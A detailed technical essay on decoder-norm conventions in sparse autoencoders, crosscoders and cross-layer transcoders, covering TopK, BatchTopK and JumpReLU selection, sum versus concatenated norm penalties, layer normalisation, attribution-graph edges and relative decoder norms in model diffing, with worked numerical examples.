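Gao and colleagues point out that TopK without encoder biases is a JumpReLU whose threshold changes with each input so that exactly k features pass. *Priors in Time* (2025) compares TopK and BatchTopK through Lagrange multipliers, which act as a penalty on each active feature. TopK has a separate multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch.

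### Why shrinking every activation gains nothing

Suppose an SAE divides all its activations by 100 and makes all its decoder vectors 100 times longer. Under TopK or BatchTopK, the order of the activations stays the same, so the same features stay active and the reconstruction doesn't change. The loss has no sparsity penalty that this rescaling could reduce.

Under JumpReLU, the threshold has to shrink along with the encoder weights, as in the conversion to unit norm. Suppose a feature has an encoder sum of 6 and a threshold of 2. If both are divided by 100 and the decoder weights are multiplied by 100, the feature's contribution doesn't change, and its penalty is still λ. Leaving the threshold at 2 would remove the penalty, but only because the new encoder sum of 0.06 would be below the threshold, which switches the feature off.

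JumpReLU sets activations below its threshold to zero, so every feature that contributes to the reconstruction is also counted. The cutoff of 0.1 in the earlier table of penalties affects only the count, so features below it can still contribute.

Counting features also removes the direct cause of shrinkage, because an active feature counts the same whatever the size of its activation. Gao and colleagues tested this by keeping each SAE's decoder and choice of active features fixed, then adjusting the nonzero activations to minimise the error. The adjustment tended to increase activations in ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs. As in the similar comparison with gated SAEs, the adjustment closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two types.

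### Where scale returns

TopK is unaffected by rescaling only if every feature has the same factor c. Rescaling one feature changes its place in the ranking. For example, let x = (3, 4) and k = 1, with two features that have no biases:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder vector | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Decoder vector | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Activation f | 6 | 4 |
| Length of contribution, f‖d‖ | 3 | 4 |
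| Squared error if only this feature is active | 16 | 9 |

Ranking by f selects A, although B contributes more and leaves a smaller error. Ranking by f‖d‖ selects B. When decoder vectors are perpendicular and each feature reconstructs its own part of the input exactly, keeping a feature lowers the squared error by (f‖d‖)², so ranking by f‖d‖ is the best possible choice. When decoder vectors overlap, this ranking may not be the best, because how much a feature lowers the error depends on which others are active.

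The example also shows that converting a TopK SAE to unit norm can change its output. Conversion sets A's encoder and decoder vectors to (1, 0), which lowers its activation to 3, so ranking by f now selects B. The same conversion would not change an ordinary ReLU SAE's output.

BatchTopK has the same problem, including after training, when it uses a single threshold for all features. With a threshold of 2, a feature with a decoder norm of 0.5 is active when its contribution exceeds 1, while one with a decoder norm of 3 is active only when its contribution exceeds 6. Converting this SAE to unit norm without changing its behaviour would require giving each feature its own threshold, equal to twice its original decoder norm.

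A unit-norm constraint removes the discrepancy, because f and f‖d‖ are then equal. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained SAEs on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, leaves the decoder norms free and ranks features by f‖d‖. This avoids both renormalising the decoder and removing the part of the gradient parallel to each decoder vector. The paper conjectures that removing that part adds noise to Adam's running averages and makes training less efficient. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) uses a similar method for crosscoders, which have several decoder vectors per feature. It multiplies each activation by the sum of the feature's decoder norms before applying BatchTopK.

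Ranking by f‖d‖ again lets each feature be rescaled separately without changing the ranking or the reconstruction error, so neither determines the decoder norms. Users of the trained SAE still have to account for the norms when steering. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports norms from 0.87 to 2.14 in a released Llama Scope SAE, and norms of exactly 1 for the features it checked in a JumpReLU SAE from Google's Gemma Scope collection.

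### Evidence from 2024

Gao and colleagues called decoder normalisation optional for TopK, but kept it because it slightly lowered reconstruction error. They tested this on GPT-2 small with a dictionary of 128k features and k = 32.

The unit-norm constraint cannot have lowered the best error a TopK SAE could achieve, since every unit-norm SAE is also allowed when norms are free. If the difference was more than chance, the constraint must have helped training find a better dictionary. This may be partly because gradients pass through the features that TopK selects but not through the selection itself, so they cannot directly correct a decoder norm that causes a feature to be ranked too high or too low. Another possible reason is that free norms change how fast each feature's encoder and decoder learn. Training a third SAE with free norms and ranking by f‖d‖ would help separate these explanations.

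In June 2024, Anthropic compared TopK and gated SAEs with its standard L1 version. It constrained the decoder norms in the TopK SAE but not in the gated SAE. This fits the problem with ranking features by f, which a gated SAE avoids by deciding separately for each feature whether it is active. Both gave a much better trade-off between L0 and squared error than the standard SAE, and they performed similarly.

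They differed more in how often their features were active:

| SAE | Average L0 | Features active on over 1% of tokens | Features active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Very frequent features tend to be harder to interpret. In a TopK run with k = 100, Anthropic found dozens of features that were active on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. The problem was much smaller at lower values of k, and a blind rating of 100 features found no discernible difference in quality between the designs. The comparison cannot show whether the norm constraint affected these frequencies, because the selection rules also differed.

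Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more features that activate very often than gated SAEs did. But even in their least sparse SAEs, fewer than 0.06% of features were active on more than 10% of tokens.

### The smoothing in JumpReLU training

A tiny change in a JumpReLU threshold usually switches no feature on or off in a given batch, so the loss has no useful gradient for the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate one from inputs whose encoder sum π falls near the threshold. For a batch of N inputs, the estimate is

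(1/(Nε)) Σ (I − λ) K((π − θ)/ε), where I = 2θ d·(x − x̂).

K is 1 when π lies within ε/2 of θ and 0 otherwise, so ε is the width of a window around the threshold. For an input exactly at the threshold, switching the feature off increases the squared error by I, if x̂ includes half the feature's contribution. When I is smaller than λ on average, keeping the feature on adds more sparsity penalty than it removes in error, so training raises the threshold.

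Rescaling the feature by c leaves θd unchanged, and therefore I as well. But it brings π and θ closer together while ε stays the same, so the window covers a wider range of the feature's original values. Take a feature with a threshold of 0.02 and a window width of 0.001, the value the paper recommends for inputs with an average squared length of 1:

| c | Threshold | Window after rescaling | Same window in the original units |
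|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.0195 to 0.0205 | 0.0195 to 0.0205 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.0015 to 0.0025 | 0.015 to 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | −0.0003 to 0.0007 | −0.03 to 0.07 |

A wider window makes the estimate less noisy but more biased, because it includes inputs on which the feature is well above or below its threshold. At c = 100, the window also includes negative encoder sums. The paper notes that thresholds can fall below half the window width, and its code includes a step to handle negative sums.

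The smoothing therefore breaks the invariance of training, although the loss remains exactly invariant, so two SAEs that compute the same function can receive different threshold updates. Making ε inversely proportional to each feature's decoder norm would remove the difference in window width.

This doesn't bring back scale collapse, because the L0 penalty sends a gradient only to the thresholds, and the encoder and decoder learn from reconstruction error alone. With plain gradient descent and very small steps, ‖d‖² − ‖w‖² − b² stays constant for each feature, instead of growing as it does under an L1 penalty.

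Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their JumpReLU SAEs with unit-norm decoders. They later found that dropping the constraint did not change the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, though they say they had not fully explored the consequences.

### The costs of hard selection

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* accepts that a top-k rule prevents scale collapse, but criticizes the rule for making the loss discontinuous, which may slow training, and for giving every input the same number of active features regardless of its complexity.

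Features A and B show how the loss can jump. Both have an activation of 4 on the input (2, 4), so a tiny change to either encoder vector decides which one is kept. The squared error is about 16 if A is kept and 4 if B is kept. Ranking by f‖d‖ removes the jump in this example, because the features swap places only when their contributions are equally long, and at that point keeping either one leaves the same error. Jumps can still occur when decoder vectors overlap or the encoder's estimate of a contribution is wrong.

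BatchTopK and JumpReLU both let the number of active features vary between inputs. In one BatchTopK SAE, Bussmann and colleagues found a single active feature on some inputs and more than 80 on others. At the same average L0, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also reconstructed them better than JumpReLU, but on Gemma it preserved the language model's predictions better than JumpReLU only at k = 16. Bussmann and colleagues did not directly test whether the features were interpretable.

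### What training code does now

Unit-norm decoders are still common in SAEs that use counting rules, although these rules don't need them to prevent scale collapse. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* lists unit-norm decoders and tied initialisation among the defaults of SAEBench, a benchmark with its own SAE training code. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) trains TopK SAEs with 65,536 features and k = 64, keeps each decoder vector at length 1 and removes the part of the gradient parallel to it.

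SAELens, a widely used open-source library, trains a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty by default, according to its documentation, *Training SAEs*. This setup needs some control of decoder norms. Users can choose TopK or BatchTopK instead, with k = 100 by default, and SAELens saves trained BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs. *Train SAEs*, the guide to OpenMOSS's library, recommends searching before training for the initial encoder and decoder scale that gives the lowest reconstruction error.

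*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still ranks features by activation alone in its BatchTopK experiments, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines BatchTopK the same way. If the decoder norms are free, this rule selects features partly by their scale, so the code should either fix the norms or multiply the activations by them before ranking.

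## Features that read from one layer and write to several

An SAE feature has one decoder vector and therefore one decoder norm. A crosscoder or CLT feature has a decoder vector, with its own norm, for every layer it writes to. There are several ways to reduce these norms to the single number required for a constraint, penalty or ranking.

### One freedom, however many decoder vectors

Suppose a feature has activation f and writes to N layers with decoder vectors d¹, …, dᴺ. Its contribution at layer l is f dˡ. Dividing f by a constant c and multiplying every decoder vector by c leaves all N contributions unchanged. The factor must be the same for every layer because the layers share one activation. Each feature therefore has one free scale, and one condition is enough to fix it.

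If a feature writes to N layers, requiring each of its decoder vectors to have length 1 imposes N conditions. One condition is enough to remove the freedom to rescale the encoder and decoder against each other, and the other N − 1 restrict what the feature can represent.

A feature with an activation of 2 and decoder norms of 3, 4 and 0 at three layers makes contributions of length 6, 8 and 0 to those layers. Its concatenated norm, which is the length of the single vector formed by concatenating its decoder vectors, is √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5, and the sum of its decoder norms is 7.

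| Condition | Decoder norms | Activation | Lengths of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as trained) | 3, 4, 0 | 2 | 6, 8, 0 |
| Norm of 1 at every layer | 1, 1, 1 | 4.67 at best | 4.67, 4.67, 4.67 |
| Concatenated norm of 1 | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 10 | 6, 8, 0 |
| Sum of norms of 1 | 0.43, 0.57, 0 | 14 | 6, 8, 0 |
| Encoder norm of 1 | 1.5, 2, 0 | 4 | 6, 8, 0 |

The last three conditions only change the feature's units. Fixing the concatenated norm or the sum sets the overall size of the decoder vectors but not their ratio (3 to 4 to 0). Fixing the encoder norm sets neither, so under a plain L1 penalty the encoder vector can still turn away from what it should detect, as in an SAE.

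Fixing the norm to the same value at every layer forces the feature to write equally strongly to all of them. Suppose its ideal contributions to three layers are 6, 8 and 0. Whatever it writes to the third layer is error, and the best activation leaves a total squared error of about 35, compared with 100 for leaving the feature off.

A dictionary could avoid this error by using two features that always activate together, each with an activation of 4. Their decoder vectors would be at an angle to each other at the first layer, giving a combined output of size 6, parallel at the second, giving 8, and opposite at the third, giving 0. The reconstruction would then be exact, but it would take two features, and their norms could no longer be used to tell which layers the pair writes to.

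Limiting the decoder norm at each layer to *at most* 1 is less restrictive. Under an L1 penalty, this amounts to fixing the largest norm at 1, because the longest decoder vector grows to that length and the others keep their ratio to it. The norms in the example become 0.75, 1 and 0, with an activation of 8.

With a plain L1 penalty, the choice of condition also determines each feature's penalty. The same feature has a penalty of 10λ if its concatenated norm is set to 1 and 14λ if its sum of norms is set to 1. As with SAEs, a researcher can get the same optimum by leaving the norms free and multiplying each activation by the chosen norm. The encoder condition gives a penalty of 4λ regardless of how many decoder vectors the feature has.

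### What an extra decoder vector costs

The next table compares the penalty under three norms, per unit of activation and of λ.

| What the dictionary contains | Sum of norms | Concatenated norm | Largest norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, norm 1 at one layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same feature with a second decoder vector of norm 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.005 | 1 |
| One feature, norm 1 at each of 18 layers | 18 | 4.24 | 1 |
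| 18 features, each with norm 1 at a different layer | 18 | 18 | 18 |

If the penalty is the sum of a feature's decoder norms, a decoder vector of length r always adds r to it. If the penalty is the norm of the concatenated decoder vectors, adding a short vector of length r to a feature of norm R adds only about r²/(2R), so writing a small amount to a new layer adds almost no penalty. Writing equally to N layers multiplies the penalty for writing to one layer by N under the sum and by √N under the concatenated norm. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* uses this comparison to argue that the concatenated norm penalizes skipped steps only lightly.

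The two penalties therefore have different optima. Suppose an isolated feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength, and could usefully contribute a length p_l at each layer l. Under the sum, each layer's contribution shrinks separately to p_l − λ/2, or to zero if that is negative, just as a unit-norm SAE feature's contribution does. Under the concatenated norm, the best contributions are the p_l all multiplied by the same factor, 1 − λ/(2‖p‖), where ‖p‖ is the Euclidean norm of the vector of p_l values. If that factor is negative, the feature stays off at every layer.

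With λ = 1 and useful contributions of 3, 4 and 0.3, penalizing the sum of the decoder norms gives 2.5, 3.5 and 0, while penalizing the concatenated norm gives 2.70, 3.60 and 0.27. The sum penalty removes the weak decoder vector, even though that vector would have improved the reconstruction. The concatenated penalty can remove a whole feature, but it never removes a single useful decoder vector from a feature that stays.

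Features that write to many layers also shrink less under the concatenated norm than under the sum. If a feature could contribute a length of 1 at each of 18 layers, the sum reduces each contribution to 0.5, while the concatenated norm reduces it only to 0.88. If the feature could contribute only 0.2 at each layer, it stays off under the sum but still contributes about 0.08 per layer under the concatenated norm.

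In a trained dictionary, the shortest decoder vectors are usually close to zero but not exactly zero. Nothing sets small decoder vectors to zero the way ReLU does for small activations, and gradient steps can move them past zero and back.

Minder and colleagues derive the same contrast by comparing a crosscoder with an SAE trained on the concatenated activations of two models. Both can produce exactly the same reconstructions, and they differ only in how the penalty combines the two decoder norms. Minder and colleagues argue that summing the norms, as the crosscoder does, pushes one of them towards zero when the feature is informative about only one model.

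### The same norm in a ranking

A larger norm raises a feature's penalty under L1, but it makes the feature more likely to be selected under TopK and BatchTopK, which use the norm to rank features. Using the sum of norms in the ranking therefore favours features that write to many layers, which the L1 penalty discourages.

For example, suppose feature P contributes a vector of length 4 at one layer, and feature Q contributes a vector of length 2.5 at each of two layers. If they don't overlap with other features, keeping P lowers the total squared error by 16, and keeping Q lowers it by 12.5. Multiplying activations by the sum of norms gives P a score of 4 and Q a score of 5, so Q is kept instead of P. Using the concatenated norm gives scores of 4 and 3.54, so P is kept, which results in lower reconstruction error.

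Minder and colleagues tried both rankings in BatchTopK crosscoders that compare a base language model with its chat-tuned version. They kept the sum because the concatenated norm did not increase the number of features that passed their tests for being specific to the chat model. They also tried selecting features separately for each model, using only that model's decoder norm, so that features that help a little in both models would not have an advantage over features that help a lot in one. More features then appeared to belong only to the chat model, but the number that passed the tests did not increase.

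### Anthropic's choice of the sum

The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues adds up the contributions of all layers before applying ReLU, so each feature also has a separate encoder vector for every layer. Including the sparsity coefficient, its loss is

Σ_l ‖x^l − x̂^l‖² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_l ‖d_i^l‖,

where x^l is the activation vector at layer l and d_i^l is the decoder vector of feature i at that layer. The second term is the 2024 norm-weighted penalty with the sum in place of the single decoder norm.

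Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the sum to the concatenated norm, though they acknowledge that treating all of a feature's decoder weights as one vector might seem more natural. The first is that the sum makes the crosscoder's loss comparable to the total loss of separate SAEs, one per layer. Suppose each of 18 SAEs has a copy of the same feature, with a decoder norm of 1. Merging the copies into one crosscoder feature leaves the sum at 18, so the loss doesn't change. Under the concatenated norm, the penalty would fall to 4.24, and the crosscoder would appear better than the SAEs even though it had only merged their features.

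The second reason is that the sum brings out features that belong to particular layers or models. In their comparisons of models, the sum gave a mixture of shared and model-specific features, while the concatenated norm tended to give only shared ones. The results differ because the two penalties treat weak decoder vectors differently. This is not clear evidence for the sum, because a penalty that removes weak decoder vectors will produce features that look model-specific whether or not the concepts are. *What decoder norms say about where a feature belongs* discusses this problem.

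Lindsey and colleagues concede that the concatenated norm gives a better trade-off between squared error and global L0, which counts each active feature once however many layers it writes to. The sum penalizes one feature writing to 18 layers as much as 18 single-layer features, although the one feature adds only 1 to global L0 and the 18 add 18. The concatenated norm penalizes the single feature less. They suggest that the concatenated norm may be preferable when neither layer-specific features nor comparisons with SAEs matter, but all their reported experiments use the sum.

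### How the crosscoder compared with separate SAEs

The main experiment trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs that had the same λ. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. The sum does not directly reward merging copies of a feature, so the loss was probably lower because merging freed dictionary entries for other features.

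The crosscoder was less efficient to train than the SAEs. With the same total number of features, it needed 18 times as much computation, because every feature has weights at every layer. At large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. The crosscoder's advantage was much larger when Lindsey and colleagues measured squared error against global L0, because a feature that persists across layers adds to the L0 of separate SAEs at every layer.

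Penalizing the sum of decoder norms did not confine features to a few layers. Many features had substantial decoder norms across most or all of the model. This is expected if information persists in the residual stream, because a decoder vector stays nonzero in every layer where its contribution exceeds the cutoff. The directions of the decoder vectors also changed from layer to layer, even where the norms stayed large. Neither penalty discourages this, because rotating a decoder vector does not change its length.

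*fmxcoders* reports that standard crosscoders spread their decoder norms evenly across layers, but that one or two layers effectively drive each feature's activation on average. Large decoder norms at many layers therefore do not show that a feature's activation depends on all of those layers.

### Reading from a single layer

A crosscoder that reads from every layer is awkward for tracing a computation, because a feature's activation can depend on layers later than the ones it helps to reconstruct. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also tested a weakly causal crosscoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones.

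This version used training computation slightly less efficiently than separate SAEs and slightly more efficiently than the full crosscoder. It needed three to four times as many features as the full crosscoder to perform equally well. One likely reason is that a weakly causal feature has to be detectable at the layer where it starts, whereas a full crosscoder can combine evidence from all layers to detect a feature.

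The computation figures came from a simple implementation. Weakly causal crosscoders use much more computation in the decoder than in the encoder, and most of it multiplies decoder vectors by activations of zero. Lindsey and colleagues note that skipping the zeros would help these crosscoders more than it would help SAEs, possibly enough to make the crosscoders more efficient than SAEs.

They also tried limiting each feature to reading from and writing to a window of K neighbouring layers. Performance changed roughly linearly as K increased from 1 (equivalent to separate SAEs) to the full depth of the model. No intermediate window was clearly the best compromise between performance and compute.

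The weakly causal design can simplify the description of a computation. If a feature at layer 10 depends on one that first appeared at layer 1, a researcher can connect them directly, without tracing eight near-copies through the layers in between. Lindsey and colleagues warn that such a description probably differs from what the model computes, and *Cross-layer transcoders and skipped intermediate steps* examines one such difference.

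CLTs also read from one layer and write to several, but they predict MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues use the penalty tanh(c × activation × concatenated norm), where c is a coefficient and the concatenated norm is the norm of the feature's decoder vectors joined into one. The tanh reduces the difference between using this norm and using the sum of the per-layer norms. Suppose c is 1 and a feature contributes a length of 1 at every layer it writes to. Writing to one layer gives a penalty of tanh(1) = 0.76. Writing to 18 layers gives tanh(4.24) with the concatenated norm and tanh(18) with the sum, both above 0.999. The 17 extra decoder vectors therefore add about 0.24 to the penalty in either case.

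This may be why Jakob Hansen found that using the sum in CLTs for Qwen 3 language models made little difference to how unevenly the active features were distributed across layers. In his LessWrong comment on the experiment, he also reports a wider range of decoder norms, which made the coefficient inside the tanh harder to set. A wider range of penalty values is expected, because two features with the same concatenated norm can have sums that differ by a factor of up to √N. Hansen describes the experiment as small and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence about the choice of norm.

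### Putting the layers on a common scale

Adding up errors and norms from different layers makes sense only if the layers have comparable scales. Suppose activations typically have length 1 at layer A and 10 at layer B, and a feature could usefully contribute 40% of that length at each layer, or 0.4 at A and 4 at B. With the sum and λ = 1, the best contributions are 0 at A and 3.5 at B, so the feature seems to belong only to layer B. Multiplying layer A's activations by 10 before training raises its useful contribution to 4 and its best contribution to 3.5, the same as at layer B.

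The concatenated norm would keep the decoder vector at A, but it would still be a tenth as long as the one at B. The reconstruction loss would also give more weight to layer B under either norm, because a 10% error in each layer adds 0.01 to the squared error at A and 1 at B.

*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating diffusion model, found that the root-mean-square size of MLP outputs ranged from 0.43 to 5.61 across layers, image and text streams, and generation steps. That is a factor of 13, so the same relative error could contribute about 170 times as much to a squared-error loss in one place as in another. *DifFRACT* trains a separate transcoder for each layer and stream, so these errors do not compete within one dictionary as they would in a CLT, but the effective strength of a given λ would still vary. The LessWrong post *normalizing sparse autoencoders* reports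 a related problem, in which training SAEs on several layers at once led to very different L0 values across layers.

Lindsey and colleagues normalise each layer's activations separately so that every layer contributes comparably to the loss. A CLT needs this scaling for both the MLP inputs and the MLP outputs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which trains CLTs on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base, scales both to an average length of √n at each layer. It then discards any token whose input or output at any layer is more than 20 times the average length, because the token's squared error could be hundreds of times the usual size. Almost all the discarded tokens were the first in their text.

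Layers with equal average length can still have unequal weight in the loss. If the mean activation vector accounts for 90% of a layer's length, it makes up about 81% of the squared length, and the decoder bias can reproduce it without any active features. The part that varies between inputs then counts only about a fifth as much as in a layer whose mean is zero. Standardisation avoids this by subtracting the mean and scaling what remains. *Chessformer* (2026) standardises each layer before training a CLT on two layers of a chess-playing transformer.

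Giving every layer equal weight is a choice, because some MLP outputs affect the model's predictions more than others. It also changes what the decoder norms measure. Normalised norms compare a feature's contribution to each layer with the usual size of that layer's activations, while norms in the original units measure how far the feature moves the network's state. For example, a feature with normalised norms of 3 and 4 at two layers whose original scales are 1 and 10 has norms of 3 and 40 in the original units, so the first layer's share of the sum falls from 43% to 7%. Converting to the original units multiplies each layer's decoder vector by a different factor, so a feature with a concatenated norm of 1 will generally have a different norm afterwards.

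Even with all layers on the same scale, features that read at different layers can start training with very different norms. Ameisen and colleagues draw each initial decoder weight uniformly between −1/√(nL) and 1/√(nL), where n is the model's width and L the number of layers, and *Cross-Layer TopK* uses the same range. The expected squared norm of each decoder vector is 1/(3L), which gives a norm of about 0.096 when L = 36. A feature that reads at the first layer has 36 decoder vectors, with a concatenated norm of about 0.58 and a sum of norms of about 3.5. A feature that reads at the last layer has only one, so both values are about 0.096.

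The first-layer feature's initial concatenated norm is therefore 6 times as large, and its initial sum of norms is 36 times as large. This matters most when features from different layers share a limit on how many can be active. *Cross-Layer TopK* allows 360 active features per token across all 36 layers. With a shared limit like this, ranking features by activation, by activation times concatenated norm, or by activation times the sum of norms can change how many active features each layer gets early in training.

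### What rescaling leaves unchanged in an attribution graph

Researchers train CLTs mainly to build attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t as

A = f_s Σ_l (d_s^l)ᵀ J_l w_t,

where w_t is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs over the layers at which s writes before t reads. The matrix J_l describes how a change at layer l reaches the target's layer through the residual stream and the attention heads, with attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values on that prompt. The decoder and encoder vectors in this formula have to be in the model's original units, because J_l comes from the original model.

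The weight of the connection is everything to the right of f_s. Suppose this weight is 3 and the source's activation is 2, so the edge is 6. If the target's other incoming edges add up to 4 and there is no bias, the target's encoder sum is 10. The table shows what happens after rescaling either feature.

| Quantity | Original | Source rescaled by 10 | Target rescaled by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source activation | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
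| Connection weight | 3 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Edge | 6 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Target's encoder sum | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Edge as a share of the target's input | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An edge depends on the scale of its target feature but not on that of its source, because the source's activation and decoder vectors scale inversely. Edges into the same feature can therefore be compared directly, but comparisons between edges into different features depend on those features' encoder norms. Edges into the model's output don't have this problem, because an output token's score can't be freely rescaled.

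The pruning method of Ameisen and colleagues removes the remaining dependence on feature scale. It takes the absolute value of every edge and normalizes each target's incoming edges to sum to 1. It then measures a feature's influence by following all paths from the feature to the output. A norm constraint can affect which features the CLT learns, but rescaling those features after training leaves the normalized edges, and therefore the pruned graph, unchanged.

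Ameisen and colleagues tested several measures of feature importance on 20 prompts by removing each feature and recording how much the model's output changed. Influence along all paths predicted the change best, followed by the direct edge to the output, and both did better than the feature's activation. Activation is a poor measure because it contains no information about where the feature writes, and its unpredictable scale may also explain part of the difference.

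Connection weights depend on the scale of both features, which matters when researchers study them independently of any particular prompt. Setting either the concatenated norm or the sum of norms to 1 for every feature fixes the weights, but the two conventions can rank connections differently. For example, one target feature might write to a single layer and another equally to 18. Changing from a concatenated norm of 1 to a sum of 1 leaves the first feature unchanged but makes the second feature's encoder vector 4.24 times as long. Every connection into the second feature becomes 4.24 times as strong, so a connection whose weight was 1 now has a weight of 4.24 and ranks above a connection of weight 3 into the first feature.

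## What decoder norms say about where a feature belongs

Rescaling a feature multiplies all its decoder norms by the same factor, so only the ratios between them are meaningful. Researchers use these ratios to judge where a feature belongs, mainly in model diffing, which compares two versions of a model, usually before and after fine-tuning. If a crosscoder feature's decoder vector for the original model is close to zero, fine-tuning appears to have added the feature.

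For a base model and its chat-tuned version, Minder and colleagues measure this with the relative decoder norm

Δ = ½(1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖)/max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

A feature that writes only to the chat model has Δ = 1, one that writes only to the base model has Δ = 0, and one with equal decoder norms in both models has Δ = 0.5. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only feature can therefore have a base decoder vector up to a fifth as long as its chat decoder vector.

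Cutoffs do not carry over from one paper to another because papers measure relative norms differently. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) divides one norm by the sum of both. A feature with norms of 1 and 0.2 scores 0.83 on this measure and 0.9 on the first.

### Three peaks

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The relative norms formed three separate peaks, one for features specific to the base model, one for features specific to the fine-tuned model, and one for shared features. Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own. Some had clear meanings, but most were not immediately interpretable.

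Lindsey and colleagues found the same three-peaked pattern of relative decoder norms within a single model. They trained a crosscoder to read the residual stream just before an MLP and reconstruct both that residual stream and the MLP's output. They interpret the peaks as features present only before the MLP, features present on both sides, and features that the MLP newly computes. One newly computed feature was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "particular", and its strongest inputs were features for individual words of this kind.

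The encoder computes the feature's activation from the residual stream before the MLP, so the two are related even if the decoder norm there is near zero. When the activation is high, the input has a larger than average component along the encoder vector. If the feature were the only one in the dictionary, its best decoder vector before the MLP would therefore be nonzero. The vector can shrink to zero because other features already reconstruct that part of the input, as the word-level features do in the example, or because the sparsity penalty outweighs the benefit of keeping it.

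### How the penalty produces the outer peaks

The sum of norms shrinks a feature's contribution to each model separately, as it does for layers. If a feature is either off or has an activation of 1, a useful contribution of length b gives a decoder norm of max(0, b − λ/2). At λ = 0.5, a contribution of 1 shrinks to 0.75, and a real contribution of 0.2 shrinks to zero. The table shows the effect on Δ.

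| Useful contributions (chat, base) | Δ without the penalty | Learned norms | Δ from learned norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 1, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.75, 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.4, 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 0.4, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.15, 0 | 1.00 |

The distortion is greatest for weak features. In the last row, the concept is half as strong in the base model as in the chat model, but judging by the norms, the base model appears to lack it.

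An outer peak can form this way even if no concept is exclusive to either model. For example, if many features could contribute 1 to the chat model and amounts spread evenly from 0 to 1 to the base model, a quarter of them end up at exactly Δ = 1, and the share that passes the 0.9 cutoff doubles from 20% to 40%. The penalty moves unequal features away from 0.5, so the middle peak at 0.5 suggests that many features do contribute about equally to both models.

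The concatenated norm would leave the Δ of an isolated feature unchanged. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that using this norm does not produce exclusive features. That doesn't prove that none exist, because the norm also lowers the penalty for merging two exclusive features that tend to be active together.

Minder and colleagues use the term "complete shrinkage" for the disappearance of a useful decoder vector. The loss function printed in their paper uses the length of each model's error instead of its square, which changes the threshold for this to happen. With their final sparsity coefficient of 0.041, a decoder vector disappears if its useful contribution is shorter than about 8% of that model's remaining error. Their crosscoder left about 16% of the variance unexplained, so the cutoff is about 3% of an activation vector's typical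 distance from the mean. A hundred perpendicular features of equal strength would each contribute about 9% of that distance. By this rough estimate, the sparsity penalty could erase contributions up to a third as strong as a typical one.

### One concept, two exclusive features

A shared concept can also look exclusive when the crosscoder reconstructs it perfectly in both models. Suppose a shared feature adds a vector of length 1 to each model's reconstruction, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. Two exclusive features with the same activation, one for each model, give the same reconstruction with a penalty of λ each, so the L1 loss is the same even though twice as many features are active. Minder and colleagues call this split latent decoupling.

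Splitting can even save space in the dictionary. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, but on inputs that only partly overlap. A clear description needs three features: one for inputs where both models represent the concept, one for the chat model alone and one for the base model alone. Two exclusive features, each covering all the inputs where its model represents the concept, achieve the same L1 loss with one fewer dictionary entry. A rule that counts active features favours the three-feature version, because it activates one feature on the overlapping inputs rather than two.

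Decoupling may help explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, studying Anthropic's models, consistently found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features for the two models, often with similar meanings. Simulated data with fixed sets of shared and exclusive concepts did not reproduce this symmetry. It appeared when the researchers drew all concepts from a common pool and let some occur in the two models on different inputs. Concepts that rarely occurred in both models at once became exclusive features, in similar numbers for each model.

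Exclusive features in the real models were also active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but reduces error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. An exclusive feature therefore has to be useful on more inputs to be included. In simulations with 700 true concepts, exclusive features were more frequent than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 entries. With 450 concepts and 4,096 entries, the difference disappeared.

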